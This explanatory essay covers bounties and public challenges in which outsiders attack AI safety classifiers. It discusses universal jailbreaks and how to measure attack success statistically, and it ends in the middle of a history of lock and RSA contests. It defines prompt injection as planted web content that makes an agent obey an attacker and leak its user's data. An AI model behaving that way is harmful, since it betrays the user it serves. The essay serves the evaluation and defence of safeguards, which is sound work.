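# Inviting outsiders to attack AI safety tools: bounties, public challenges and what they prove

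## What it means to invite outsiders to attack a safety tool

AI companies use safeguards to stop their systems from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Some invite outsiders to break these safeguards and pay those who succeed. The practice comes from computer security, where firms reward people who report flaws in their software. AI developers have extended it to the behaviour of their models.

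In the summer of 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered selected researchers access to an unreleased safeguard in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. The researchers received ten questions that the model was supposed to refuse, and they could use any technique they liked. Anthropic promised up to $15,000 for a single technique that got all ten answered in detail. The following February it published the safeguard, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and opened a week-long public demo with eight questions.

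### The vocabulary

The safeguard in that test was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers they judge harmful. Anthropic used one kind to check what the user sends and another to check what the model writes back. To train them, the company first wrote principles that separate allowed from disallowed content (a recipe for mustard is allowed, but a recipe for mustard gas is not). Claude then generated many sample requests and answers of both types, including translations and imitations of known attacks, and the classifiers learned from these samples.

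A bounty tests whether attackers can get harmful answers past a classifier, but not how often the classifier refuses harmless questions, so a safeguard that refused everything would pass. The prototype that the researchers attacked refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, and Anthropic had to rework it to make it practical.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Many jailbreaks are narrow and depend on the wording of one question. A *universal jailbreak* is one technique that works across a set of forbidden requests. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because serious harm usually takes several steps. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 that a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them.

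In practice, the organiser's list of questions defines what counts as a "universal" jailbreak. For its first biology bounty, OpenAI asked for one prompt that would get ten questions answered from a clean chat (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025). Even a fixed list leaves room for judgement. Four entrants got answers to all eight questions in Anthropic's 2025 demo, but the company accepted only one of the four jailbreaks as clearly universal.

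Testers often report results as an *attack success rate*, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The rate means little unless the reader knows what counted as an attempt. Anthropic reported a rate of 86% for an unguarded model and 4.4% for the same model behind classifiers, counting each of 10,000 machine-generated prompts as an attempt. A person who gets through once in 500 prompts has found a working jailbreak, even though their success rate is only 0.2%.

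*Prompt injection* differs from a jailbreak in that the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker. Someone plants instructions in a web page or other material read by an AI agent, which is a system that acts for a person, for instance by operating a browser. The agent then obeys the attacker instead of its user. OpenAI (2026) offered rewards through its Safety Bug Bounty for injections that make an agent do something harmful or leak the user's data, provided the attack works at least half of the time. Others use the term more loosely. A taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, summarised in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, lists both direct and indirect prompt injection, and Anthropic counted prompt injection among the techniques that worked in its demo, where the users were the attackers.

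*Red-teaming* means attacking a system on its owner's behalf, or with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses. The term comes from security, where a red team imitates an adversary. Outside testing also includes expert probing, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates from red-teaming. In expert probing, specialists work through realistic tasks with a model and score how much it helped them. In OpenAI's biology exercise, the experts used a version of the model that answers any request, so they had no safeguard to defeat.

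A *bug bounty* is a standing or time-limited offer of money for reports of flaws that meet published criteria. A *safety bounty* pays for reports of harmful model behaviour or defeated safeguards rather than ordinary software flaws. The *scope* of either is the list of systems, flaws and methods that the programme allows and pays for, and a programme's name is a poor guide to its scope. Anthropic runs a public bounty on HackerOne, a platform through which researchers report flaws to companies. Its May 2026 policy covers infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, which people can report by email instead. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty also excludes jailbreaks, which the company covers in occasional private campaigns. Yet jailbreaks are probably the first thing a newspaper reader will think of on learning that a developer pays for flaws in its AI.

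*Coordinated disclosure* means telling the owner of a flaw first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. Some organisations set the delay in advance. From January 2027, Anthropic will give other software makers 30 days to fix serious flaws that its models find in their products, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). The bounty policy for flaws in Anthropic's own systems sets no fixed delay. It refers researchers to HackerOne's guidelines and asks them to stay silent until the company confirms in writing that they may speak.

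A *safe harbour* is a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. HackerOne supplies companies with two standard statements, one for traditional security research and one for research on AI systems. A promise written for traditional security research may not cover research on AI systems. Anthropic asked participants in its 2025 demo to follow its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. The version of that policy from 14 February 2025, four days after the demo closed, excludes adversarial testing of models.

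### The forms an invitation takes

An invitation can be a contract with a testing organisation or an email address at the foot of a blog post. The two have little in common except that someone outside the company looks for faults.

Contracted testers get the deepest access. OpenAI has given outside organisations early versions of its models before release, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the model's written reasoning. It offers all of them compensation, either money or free use of its models, and says this never depends on the results. A bounty, by contrast, pays testers only if they succeed.

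Bounties on the most dangerous subjects are usually private. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) accepts applications at any time, gives those it admits a set of harmful biological questions, and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a continuing private programme in July 2026 and doubled the reward to $50,000. The reason Anthropic (2025) gave for making an earlier round invite-only was that it wanted to answer submissions promptly, not that the material was dangerous.

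The organiser of a mass competition does not have to have developed the models being attacked. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, reported that Gray Swan had put up $300,000 in prizes for people who find ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies.

A developer can also ask for criticism of a document. In a 2026 post, Anthropic shared a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and asked for "feedback and critique" by email. According to Quartz (2026), it was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, among others. Reviewing the draft doesn't involve attacking a system, and the post offers no prize for finding a mistake in the scale.

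| Form | Who may take part | What they see | Who judges success | Who may publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted testers | Organisations the developer chooses | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | The testers, by their own methods | The testers, after the developer approves the text | OpenAI, 2025 |
| Vetted private bounty | Applicants the developer accepts | The guarded model and the secret questions | The developer, at its sole discretion | The developer; testers need its consent | Anthropic, 2026 |
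| Open demo | Anyone, for a few days | The guarded model, the questions and a grader's verdict | An automated grader, then the developer | The developer reports results; it asks testers to follow its disclosure policy | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Mass competition | Entrants to a contest | Models from several developers | The organiser, under the contest's rules | Depends on the contest's rules | Kahn, on Gray Swan |
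| Permanent public programme | Researchers who accept the rules | The products as customers get them | The developer's staff | The researcher, once the developer agrees on timing | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Call for criticism of a document | Anyone | The published draft | Nobody; the developer decides what to adopt | Anyone | Anthropic, 2026 |

In the private bounty, the open demo and the permanent programme, the company that owns the safeguard also decides whether an attack on it succeeded. Testers with more access also tend to have less freedom to speak. Contracted testers and vetted bounty hunters see things that the public cannot, but they need the company's permission to write about them.

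### Reasons that developers state

The most common reason companies give for inviting outside attacks is to find flaws their own staff have missed. OpenAI says that outside assessors protect against blind spots and "self-confirmation", the tendency of a team to find what it expects in its own work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that outsiders bring specialised expertise, which matters most in fields where a developer lacks the data or knowledge to run a test itself. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has the narrower aim of catching abuse that does real damage but would not count as a security vulnerability under the company's older bounty.

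Anthropic gave a different reason for its public demo. It wanted to test the classifiers "under real-world conditions", beyond what it had done for its paper, and to gather data before deployment. Anyone could try any idea, as in the real world, but Anthropic later noted that the demo was unrealistic in other ways. Entrants had an automated grader to check whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would lack, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, which it would not do in live service.

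Developers sometimes invite attacks to check whether they have met a deployment standard. Anthropic's spring 2025 bounty round tested safeguards meant to help it reach its "AI Safety Level 3" standard. The standard is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own framework for deciding when it may release more capable models. One threshold in the framework covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic said it could deploy such a model if safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The results of a bounty used this way inform a release decision, and the company making that decision has a commercial interest in a finding that nobody broke the safeguards.

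The developer may also want to test something other than the safeguard. Anthropic lists four aims for its current private programme, and one is to check whether its monitoring systems notice attacks. Failed attacks are useful for that check too. The company pays only for jailbreaks, but the terms let it keep and use all the data that participants submit.

Another of the four aims is to provide one central, legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. Anthropic began accepting such reports in May 2025, including jailbreaks people had found on social media or forums. This aim is also common in ordinary software security. OpenAI's security bounty encourages researchers to disclose flaws responsibly and now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional finding, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*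 (2026).

Developers give two other reasons: they have made commitments through governments, and they want evidence to support what they tell the public about their products. Anthropic said in 2024 that its bounty was in line with commitments it had made with other AI companies, at the White House and through the G7. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safety measures.

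### Reasons that observers infer

Outsiders most readily suspect that companies invite attacks to gain credibility. OpenAI states openly that by inviting external experts it aims "to foster trust" in its evaluations and safeguards, but observers can only infer how much this motive matters compared with the search for flaws. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, offers indirect evidence. It says many companies are reluctant to let researchers test their systems because they fear exposing flaws in their products. If that is right, an invitation is risky for a company with a weak product, and a company that issues one may expect some trust in return.

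The Spanish security blog El lado del mal, in *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), describes bounty platforms as places that companies trust to spare them unpleasant surprises from researchers. This suggests that companies also want control over bad news, which is close to the stated aim of a single legitimate channel, described from the companies' point of view.

There is less evidence that companies use these programmes to recruit. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names recruitment as an aim in these announcements. Anthropic did advertise open research jobs, including work on jailbreak robustness, below the results of its demo. The file on its website that tells researchers where to report flaws also links to its careers page, though the common format for such files includes a field for that link. The better evidence concerns the testers. In *A Safe Harbor for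 AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers may hold back from unwelcome testing because they fear it would hurt their chances of a job at the companies. Some of the people who attack a company's safeguards may therefore hope to work there, whether or not the company means its bounty as a recruiting tool.

Finally, publicity seems to be a motive, judging by how companies run these events. Almost 14,000 people tried Anthropic's demo, but only 339 got past even one question, so most of the people it reached were not capable attackers. Fortune covered the relaunch of Gray Swan's contest as an exclusive. Private bounties offer less publicity because participants sign non-disclosure agreements, but Anthropic's rules let them say publicly that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need the company's permission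 to say anything about what they found.

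## What a failed or successful attack can prove

Suppose a developer claims that no single technique will defeat its safeguard on all ten of its forbidden questions. One person who finds such a technique disproves the claim, but a thousand failed attempts don't prove it, because the next person might succeed. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that this is true of security in general. People can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure, because they would have to observe it avoiding bad outcomes indefinitely.

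The asymmetry also limits what a developer can learn about its defences. If it adds a second classifier after a successful attack and no further attack succeeds, it still doesn't know whether it needed the second classifier. Herley shows that no observation can refute the claim that a measure is necessary, so developers keep adding defences and never find evidence that one is unnecessary. He mentions that he has used a six-character lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't prove the password safe but doesn't support the usual advice against it either.

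A developer can make its claim testable by adding a limit, such as a period, a budget or a rate. For example, "Nobody in this programme will find a universal jailbreak within 30 days" can be judged true or false by day 30. But even if the claim proves true, it covers only those people and those days. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) treats such limits as normal in the field. Drawing on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, it argues that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories and even mathematical theorems do. On that view, successful attacks are the most valuable result of a bounty.

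### What a success refutes

A successful attack refutes the claim that no attack exists, but it may not refute a claim about how often attacks succeed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, compares two possible harm rates, 1% and 0.5%, for a model tested with 520 independent prompts. The tester should expect about five harmful answers at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. If only one turns up, a headline that the model "failed" would be accurate, even though the result favours the lower rate by about seven to one.

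This matters less for a universal jailbreak, because whoever finds one can reuse it and share it. The developer's concern is whether such a technique exists, and one confirmed case proves that it does.

A reported success has to be confirmed. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated test that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that the scoring program had flagged because they quoted the harmful phrase back. The paper estimates that simple pattern-matching scorers catch about 90% of genuine successes but also flag about 30% of harmless answers. If 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, such a scorer flags 9 of them, along with 297 of the 990 failures, so only about 3% of the reported successes are real. An organiser who pays for jailbreaks therefore needs someone to check each one, and preferably to reproduce it.

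Scoring errors do more damage when people compare success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example of two systems on which exactly half of all attacks succeed. A judge that is right 80% of the time on both can still report 60% for one system and 46% for the other if it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. They distinguish such comparisons from red-teaming as an "existence proof", which looks for examples of bad behaviour without measuring anything. Bounties are usually good at finding such examples, but organisers run into problems when they turn the outcome into a number.

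### The rule of three

When every attack fails, statistics can still put a ceiling on the success rate. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that n attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

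(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np is about 3, and the upper limit for p is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

The rule became known through medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate much above 3%, but can't call the operation free of risk.

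If 600 people, working separately, each make one attempt to defeat a safeguard and all fail, the upper limit on the true success rate is 3/600, or 0.5%. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of all 600 attempts failing. The developer can fairly say that the test is compatible with any rate from zero to 0.5%, but not that the rate is zero or even probably near zero.

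A reader's conclusions should also depend on what they already knew. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises using 95% limits as cautious estimates when an event has not yet occurred. It recommends using all the available information and showing the full remaining uncertainty, because a deliberately cautious figure can lead to bad decisions later. For a safeguard, that information would include how long similar safeguards lasted. If attackers broke the last three within a week, readers should be more suspicious of a clean result on the fourth than the formula alone would justify.

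A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass a 520-prompt test without a single harmful answer about 95% of the time. She also works out how much testing a strict regulator would need. The regulator starts with even odds between a given harm rate and half that rate, and treats releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator would need 915 prompts without a harmful answer if the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The size of the deployment also matters. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a company expecting a million queries has to account for the one-in-a-million query.

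### Why the rule misleads when people attack

The rule of three suits machine-generated prompts better than human attempts. A person who fails learns something and changes the next attempt. People also share ideas, so fifty entrants may all try the same published trick. In either case, the number of attempts overstates how much of the safeguard anyone has tested.

Kaur proposes counting campaigns. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the reply to the last, has carried out one trial. A new trial requires a different person with no shared knowledge. If the 600 attempts in the invented test came from 20 separate experts, n is 20, and the upper limit rises from 0.5% to about 14%. That limit now applies to the chance that an expert's whole campaign succeeds, which is closer to what a developer wants to know.

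Attempts that resemble each other fall in between. Statisticians divide the sample size by a *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of related attempts and ρ measures how strongly results within a group are correlated. With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 600 attempts then carry about as much information as 176 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 1.7%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly, but the correction certainly raises the limit.

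The other assumption is that the attacks in the test resemble those that the safeguard will face later. If real adversaries use a method that the rules forbid, or that no entrant thought of, a clean result puts no limit on how often they will succeed, however large the sample. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions that ordinary users had put to chatbots. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. She notes that the comparison did not cover deliberate attackers, whose prompts may be much closer to the tests. To her knowledge, nobody has published a large collection of real attacks that would settle the matter.

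A skilled attack campaign can provide far more evidence than a large set of prompts, depending on how much its chance of success differs between a weak safeguard and a strong one. Suppose a team would break a weak safeguard 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the safeguard is strong rise by a factor of nine, because the team had a 90% chance of failing against a strong safeguard and a 10% chance against a weak one. Kaur calculates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence if the weak safeguard fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and the strong one on 1 in 2,000. If the team would instead break the strong safeguard 85% of the time, its failure would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

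These percentages are illustrative, and the real ones are hard to measure. Kaur proposes a *positive control*, in which the same team also attacks a model known to be vulnerable. If the team also fails against that model, its failure against the new safeguard shows little except that the team was weak. She writes that few developers report the result of such a test, although they routinely build models that could serve as controls.

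### Low rates and many tries

Attackers can also try more than once. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.5%, the upper limit from the invented test of 600 people, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. It passes 50% at 139 tries and reaches 99% before 1,000. A developer can therefore truthfully report that a safeguard survived 600 separate attempts, while an attacker who keeps trying for an afternoon still has a good chance of getting through.

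The formula also explains why published success rates can differ so much. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. For the first method, the experimenters had sampled 392 answers to each question and picked the most promising one, so in effect a single success was enough. For the second, they had taken only one answer to each question. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The two scores measured different things, so the gap between them could not show which method was better.

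A single average p can also mislead, because some requests are much easier to get past a safeguard than others. Suppose 10% of forbidden requests succeed 5% of the time and the rest never do. The average is again 0.5%. After 100 tries on each request, an attacker has answers to about 10% of them, but the simple formula predicts 39%. More tries barely help after that. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that accounts for this variation. It uses about 100 attempts on each request to estimate how the chance of success varies across requests, then predicts the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Its predictions were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with about twelve for a simpler method. The ranking of attacks can also change with more attempts. Against one OpenAI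 model, an attack that did worse than a rival on the first try had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

All of this assumes that the attacker can keep trying. A company that notices repeated attempts and closes the account reduces k, which may protect users better than slightly reducing p. Organisers should state whether their contest allowed unlimited attempts, which tests the safeguard alone, or banned entrants after a few failures, which tests the safeguard and account closures together.

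### Schneier's case against contests

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier objected to this practice in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), long before anyone applied it to AI. He was writing about companies that offered a prize for breaking their encryption or firewall, then presented the unclaimed prize as proof that the product was secure.

He complained that the rules made the attacker's task artificial. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, and they count a partial weakness as a finding. Contest organisers often withheld the design and decided in advance what would count as a break. Nobody won a prize offered in the 1980s for breaking the cipher FEAL, although cryptographers broke it repeatedly outside the contest.

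He also pointed out that nobody controls how contestants spend their effort. Ten people who spend 100 hours each may have done 1,000 hours of analysis, or they may all have tried the same thing. They may also not be competent. If no one wins, the organiser doesn't know how much competent analysis was done.

At $125 an hour for a competent analyst, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks' work, which Schneier thought was too little time even to read through the code. The analyst might also find nothing, lose to a faster rival or deal with a company that refuses to pay. Paid analysis or publishable work is a better use of the time. Anthropic's current top AI bounty is larger, at $35,000, and would cover seven weeks at Schneier's rate, before allowing for inflation. But an expert who sees a one-in-ten chance of winning would value it at $3,500, or 28 hours' work.

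Schneier compared a contest to offering $10,000 to anyone who breaks into his house and steals a book. If nobody does, perhaps no burglar heard about the offer, or perhaps one got in, looked around and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to take.

Schneier shows that an unclaimed prize is weak evidence when nobody knows how much effort went into winning it, but he goes too far in concluding that these contests prove nothing. If the organiser knows that several able people spent serious time on the target, and that such people usually break weak ones, their failure is evidence in the sense that Kaur describes. Schneier's own view that trust in a system should depend on how much analysis it has received implies the same. He also accepted some contests as fair. His company was offering $10,000 for the best criticism of its cipher Twofish, with the design fully public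 and no fixed definition of a win.

That effort can be measured. *Conference Report*, an account of a 1996 meeting on computer assurance, describes an experiment in which researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden had students try to break into a system and recorded the time. The times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours, so such a system would have about a 14% chance of lasting eight hours of the same work without a breach. If organisers reported the hours as well as the outcome, readers could do this calculation themselves.

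### Cost to break

The economic reply to Schneier is that a well-designed market can measure strength without anyone counting hours. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring a system's *cost to break*, the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Payments for flaws set upper and lower bounds on this cost.

To find an upper limit on the cost to break a system, a buyer offers money for a working attack. If someone sells one for $20,000, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $20,000. To find a lower limit, the developer offers a fixed reward for each distinct flaw and repairs each one reported. Anyone who believed they could find another flaw for less than the reward would do so. Once reports stop, the developer can therefore claim that breaking the system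 costs at least as much as the reward.

If the reward starts high, the developer may have to overpay for many easy flaws, so Schechter suggests starting low and raising it over time. The tester who can find a flaw most cheaply would like to wait for a higher reward, but once the reward covers the next cheapest tester's costs, that tester could claim it first. The developer therefore pays close to what each flaw costs to find.

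Schneier's calculation and Schechter's measure are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. An unclaimed prize of $10,000 shows, at best, that nobody expected to break the system for less than $10,000. Schneier equates that amount with two weeks of one expert's time and considers the result hardly worth announcing. Schechter would call it a low measurement and tell the developer to raise the prize.

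The lower limit holds only if enough capable people know about the offer and trust the developer to pay, and if the developer pays for every flaw and fixes it. The reward also has to be compared with the total an attacker could gain. In Schechter's example, a system that costs $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can spread that cost over ten or more thefts. Schechter and Smith study this case in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, where a thief uses one vulnerability against many organisations that have installed the same product. A universal jailbreak raises a similar problem, since an attacker has to find it only once and can then use it on request after request.

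An unclaimed bounty is also a weaker measure of security when the attacker isn't after money. An unclaimed $50,000 reward suggests that a jailbreak would be a poor investment for a fraudster, but it is much weaker evidence about a group that wants a weapon and will spend whatever it has.

### Who turns up

Google's main bounty programme provides some evidence about the effect of higher rewards. In July 2024 Google raised the programme's posted rewards for the most serious flaws by up to 200%. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google, compares the months before and after. Reports of high-value flaws increased. Experienced participants turned to more valuable targets, and a small number of highly productive newcomers joined, but the total number of newcomers did not rise. Across all types of flaw, the programme received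 about 13 more reports a month, an increase of 37%, though the paper found no conclusive evidence that the higher rewards caused that overall rise.

These were software flaws, and nobody assigned the increase at random, but the pattern still helps in interpreting an unclaimed prize. A larger reward may barely change the number of entrants and still make the test more demanding, because the few extra people it attracts are the ones most likely to succeed.

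Entry rules also affect who takes part. Many programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) notes that this gives researchers a reason to submit early. The rule also puts the whole risk of duplicated work on them, which may discourage people who need months for a difficult attack. An invitation-only programme can pick skilled people but excludes anyone the organiser has never heard of. A confidentiality agreement removes the chance to publish, which Schneier considered a better reason for an expert to take part than the prize.

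Attackers can also sell a flaw to someone other than the developer. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply to Schneier on the cypherpunks mailing list, objects that those who break a product may keep quiet, wait until it ships and then profit from the flaw. Schechter's scheme deals with this only as long as the developer outbids everyone else. If criminals pay $100,000 for what the developer buys at $30,000, the people who report flaws will mostly be those who would never have sold to criminals, and a lack of reports will be weak evidence that the others have found nothing.

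### When an invitation is a signal

Even before any attack has taken place, people sometimes infer that a company must be confident in its product because it invited attackers. Whether this follows depends on how much a company with a weak product would lose by making the same invitation. Economists call an action a *costly signal* when those with something to hide would lose too much by copying it. A slogan is not a costly signal, because any company can print one. Schechter recalls that Oracle promoted its products as "unbreakable", only for people to report new vulnerabilities.

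Suppose a company gains G in trust if its safeguard survives a public challenge and loses L if someone breaks it. Let q be the chance of a break that becomes public. The company gains on average by inviting attackers if (1 − q)G is greater than qL, that is, if q is below G/(G + L). The invitation separates strong safeguards from weak ones if q is below that threshold for strong safeguards and above it for weak ones.

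In an invented example, G is $1 million and L is $4 million, so the threshold is 20%. A company with a strong safeguard, which has a 5% chance of breaking, expects to gain $0.75 million by inviting attacks. A company with a weak safeguard, which has a 60% chance of breaking, expects to lose $2 million and so does not invite them. An observer who sees the invitation can then infer that the safeguard is strong. The table shows what happens when the organiser changes one feature of the design.

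| Design | What changes | Strong safeguard: expected result | Weak safeguard: expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open challenge, public results, independent judge | Nothing | +$0.75 million | −$2 million |
| Secret results | A break costs the company no trust | +$0.95 million | +$0.40 million |
| Narrow scope | Chance of a break falls to 1% (strong) and 10% (weak) | +$0.95 million | +$0.50 million |
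| Owner as judge | The owner rejects five of every six real breaks, and entrants stay silent | +$0.96 million | +$0.50 million |

In each of the last three designs, the company with the weak safeguard gains by inviting attackers, so it will invite them too, and the invitation no longer shows which company has the strong safeguard. The narrow scope also makes the outcome weaker evidence. In the open challenge, the strong safeguard is about 2.4 times as likely to survive as the weak one (95% against 40%), but under the narrow scope it is only 1.1 times as likely.

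In this model, the signal is credible because the company risks everyone hearing about a break. The prize hardly matters, since $35,000 is small next to the trust at stake and the company pays it only if someone wins.

Even in an open challenge, two complications weaken the inference that a company inviting attacks has a strong safeguard. The company may not know how strong its safeguard is, in which case the invitation shows at most that it is optimistic. It may also invite attacks because it expects its product to have serious flaws and wants to find and fix them. That is a sensible use of a bounty, and probably a better one than advertising, but it means the invitation alone doesn't show that the product is strong.

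There is often a good reason for secrecy too, particularly when the successful answers concern biological weapons. The company can keep those answers confidential and still disclose how many people succeeded. Schechter dealt with a related problem, in which a company that bought a flaw in a rival's product would not want the rival to learn the details. He proposed having a trusted third party confirm that the attack worked and that the buyer had paid the stated price, while keeping the method secret. An outside judge could play the same role in an AI bounty by confirming and publishing the number of successful attacks, whether or not the developer liked the result.

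## Public challenges and bug bounties before AI

A security contest had outside judges as early as 1851. The London lockmaker Bramah had displayed a lock in its shop window for decades, offering 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument that picked it. When the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs took up the offer, three arbitrators supervised his attempt. Contests this old have one advantage over AI bounties as evidence, because we know what happened to the products afterwards.

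### The locks of 1851

Hobbs had come to the Great Exhibition to represent a rival American lockmaker. He first attacked the "detector lock" of another London firm, Chubb & Son. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015) recounts that the lock had already survived several weeks of work by a convict in 1824 and seven hours by another challenger in 1832. Hobbs opened it within thirty minutes. But he had made no agreement with Chubb and had first opened the lock in private, so the firm disputed the result and was still writing to the press about it in 1890.

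The Bramah contest had clearer rules. According to *Bramah's 'Challenge Lock'*, the two sides signed an agreement on 19 July that gave Hobbs 30 days. He had to work on the premises and leave the lock undamaged, but he could bring any tools he liked. He opened it after 51 hours of work over 16 days. The arbitrators were unhappy, because no burglar could have worked that way, but they paid him, as the Linda Hall Library notes.

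Before Hobbs, only one person had tried for the prize, a mechanic who gave up after a week in 1817, so the lock's long reputation rested on about a week of known effort to open it.

The contest differed from real burglary in two ways. Hobbs had exclusive access to the lock for 16 days and could leave an instrument in the keyhole throughout, which made his task easier than a thief's. The rules also banned force, which thieves preferred. In the 1860s the safe-maker George Price examined 36 recent safe-breakings and found that the thieves had picked the lock in only two. In 1865 a gang robbed a jeweller in Cornhill, London, by forcing the door of his safe without touching the lock. Churchill argues that the contests had led manufacturers to focus too much on locks and neglect the design of safes. The rules of a contest can therefore distort what a company defends as well as what the public believes.

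Losing did Chubb little harm. Its sales revenue roughly doubled over the following decade, helped by a growing economy. Customers replaced old locks with new models, and inventors applied for a flurry of lock patents. This case fits poorly with the idea that a company loses trust when someone breaks its product, perhaps because the publicity increased demand for good locks in general.

The contests changed how people thought about security. Before 1851 the public regarded the Chubb and Bramah locks as permanently unpickable. By the end of the decade Hobbs was arguing that every lock needed repeated public testing against the burglars of the day. Edwin Cotterill disagreed. Hobbs had failed to pick one of his locks within a 24-hour limit in 1854, and in 1862 Cotterill was still saying that it was too late to dispute the security of his locks.

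### A cipher with a $100 prize

In August 1977 Scientific American printed a message encrypted with a new method called RSA. Its inventors offered $100 to the first person who could read it. RSA relies on a large public number that is the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can decrypt the message. The public number in this challenge had 129 digits, so it became known as RSA-129. Anyone could check a proposed answer by encrypting it and comparing the result with the printed text, so nobody had to judge the entries.

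Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number of the kind it uses would take 40 quadrillion years, even if a computer could do each multiplication step in a nanosecond. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* describes how Atkins, Graff and colleagues factored a 129-digit number in under eight months. They recruited about 600 volunteers over the Internet and used spare time on more than 1,600 of the volunteers' machines. On 2 April 1994 they found the number's two prime factors and decrypted the message, which became the title of their paper.

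Their method looks for two numbers, x and y, such that the public number r divides x² − y² exactly. Since x² − y² equals (x − y)(x + y), there is about a 50% chance that one prime divides x − y and the other divides x + y. In that case, the largest number that divides both r and x − y is one of the primes. The volunteers' machines collected more than eight million partial results, which the organisers combined into suitable pairs. The first three pairs failed, but the fourth produced the primes.

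Faster computers explain only part of the error in Rivest's estimate. Atkins and colleagues calculate that a newer factoring method would have had a fair chance of solving the problem in two months on the hypothetical machine he used for his estimate, 240 quadrillion times faster than he predicted. Rivest no longer remembered how he reached his figure.

Seventeen years without a winner had provided little evidence of RSA's strength. The prize was tiny, and it had officially expired in 1982, although nobody involved remembered this until someone solved the puzzle. The solution was much more informative because it showed how much computing time this attack took. Atkins and colleagues used that figure to estimate that an organisation with a few million dollars and a few months could break the 512-bit RSA keys then in common use. They could measure the effort because each machine's results added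 to a shared total, unlike separate attempts to break a lock or an AI safeguard.

### Three days with a purpose-built machine

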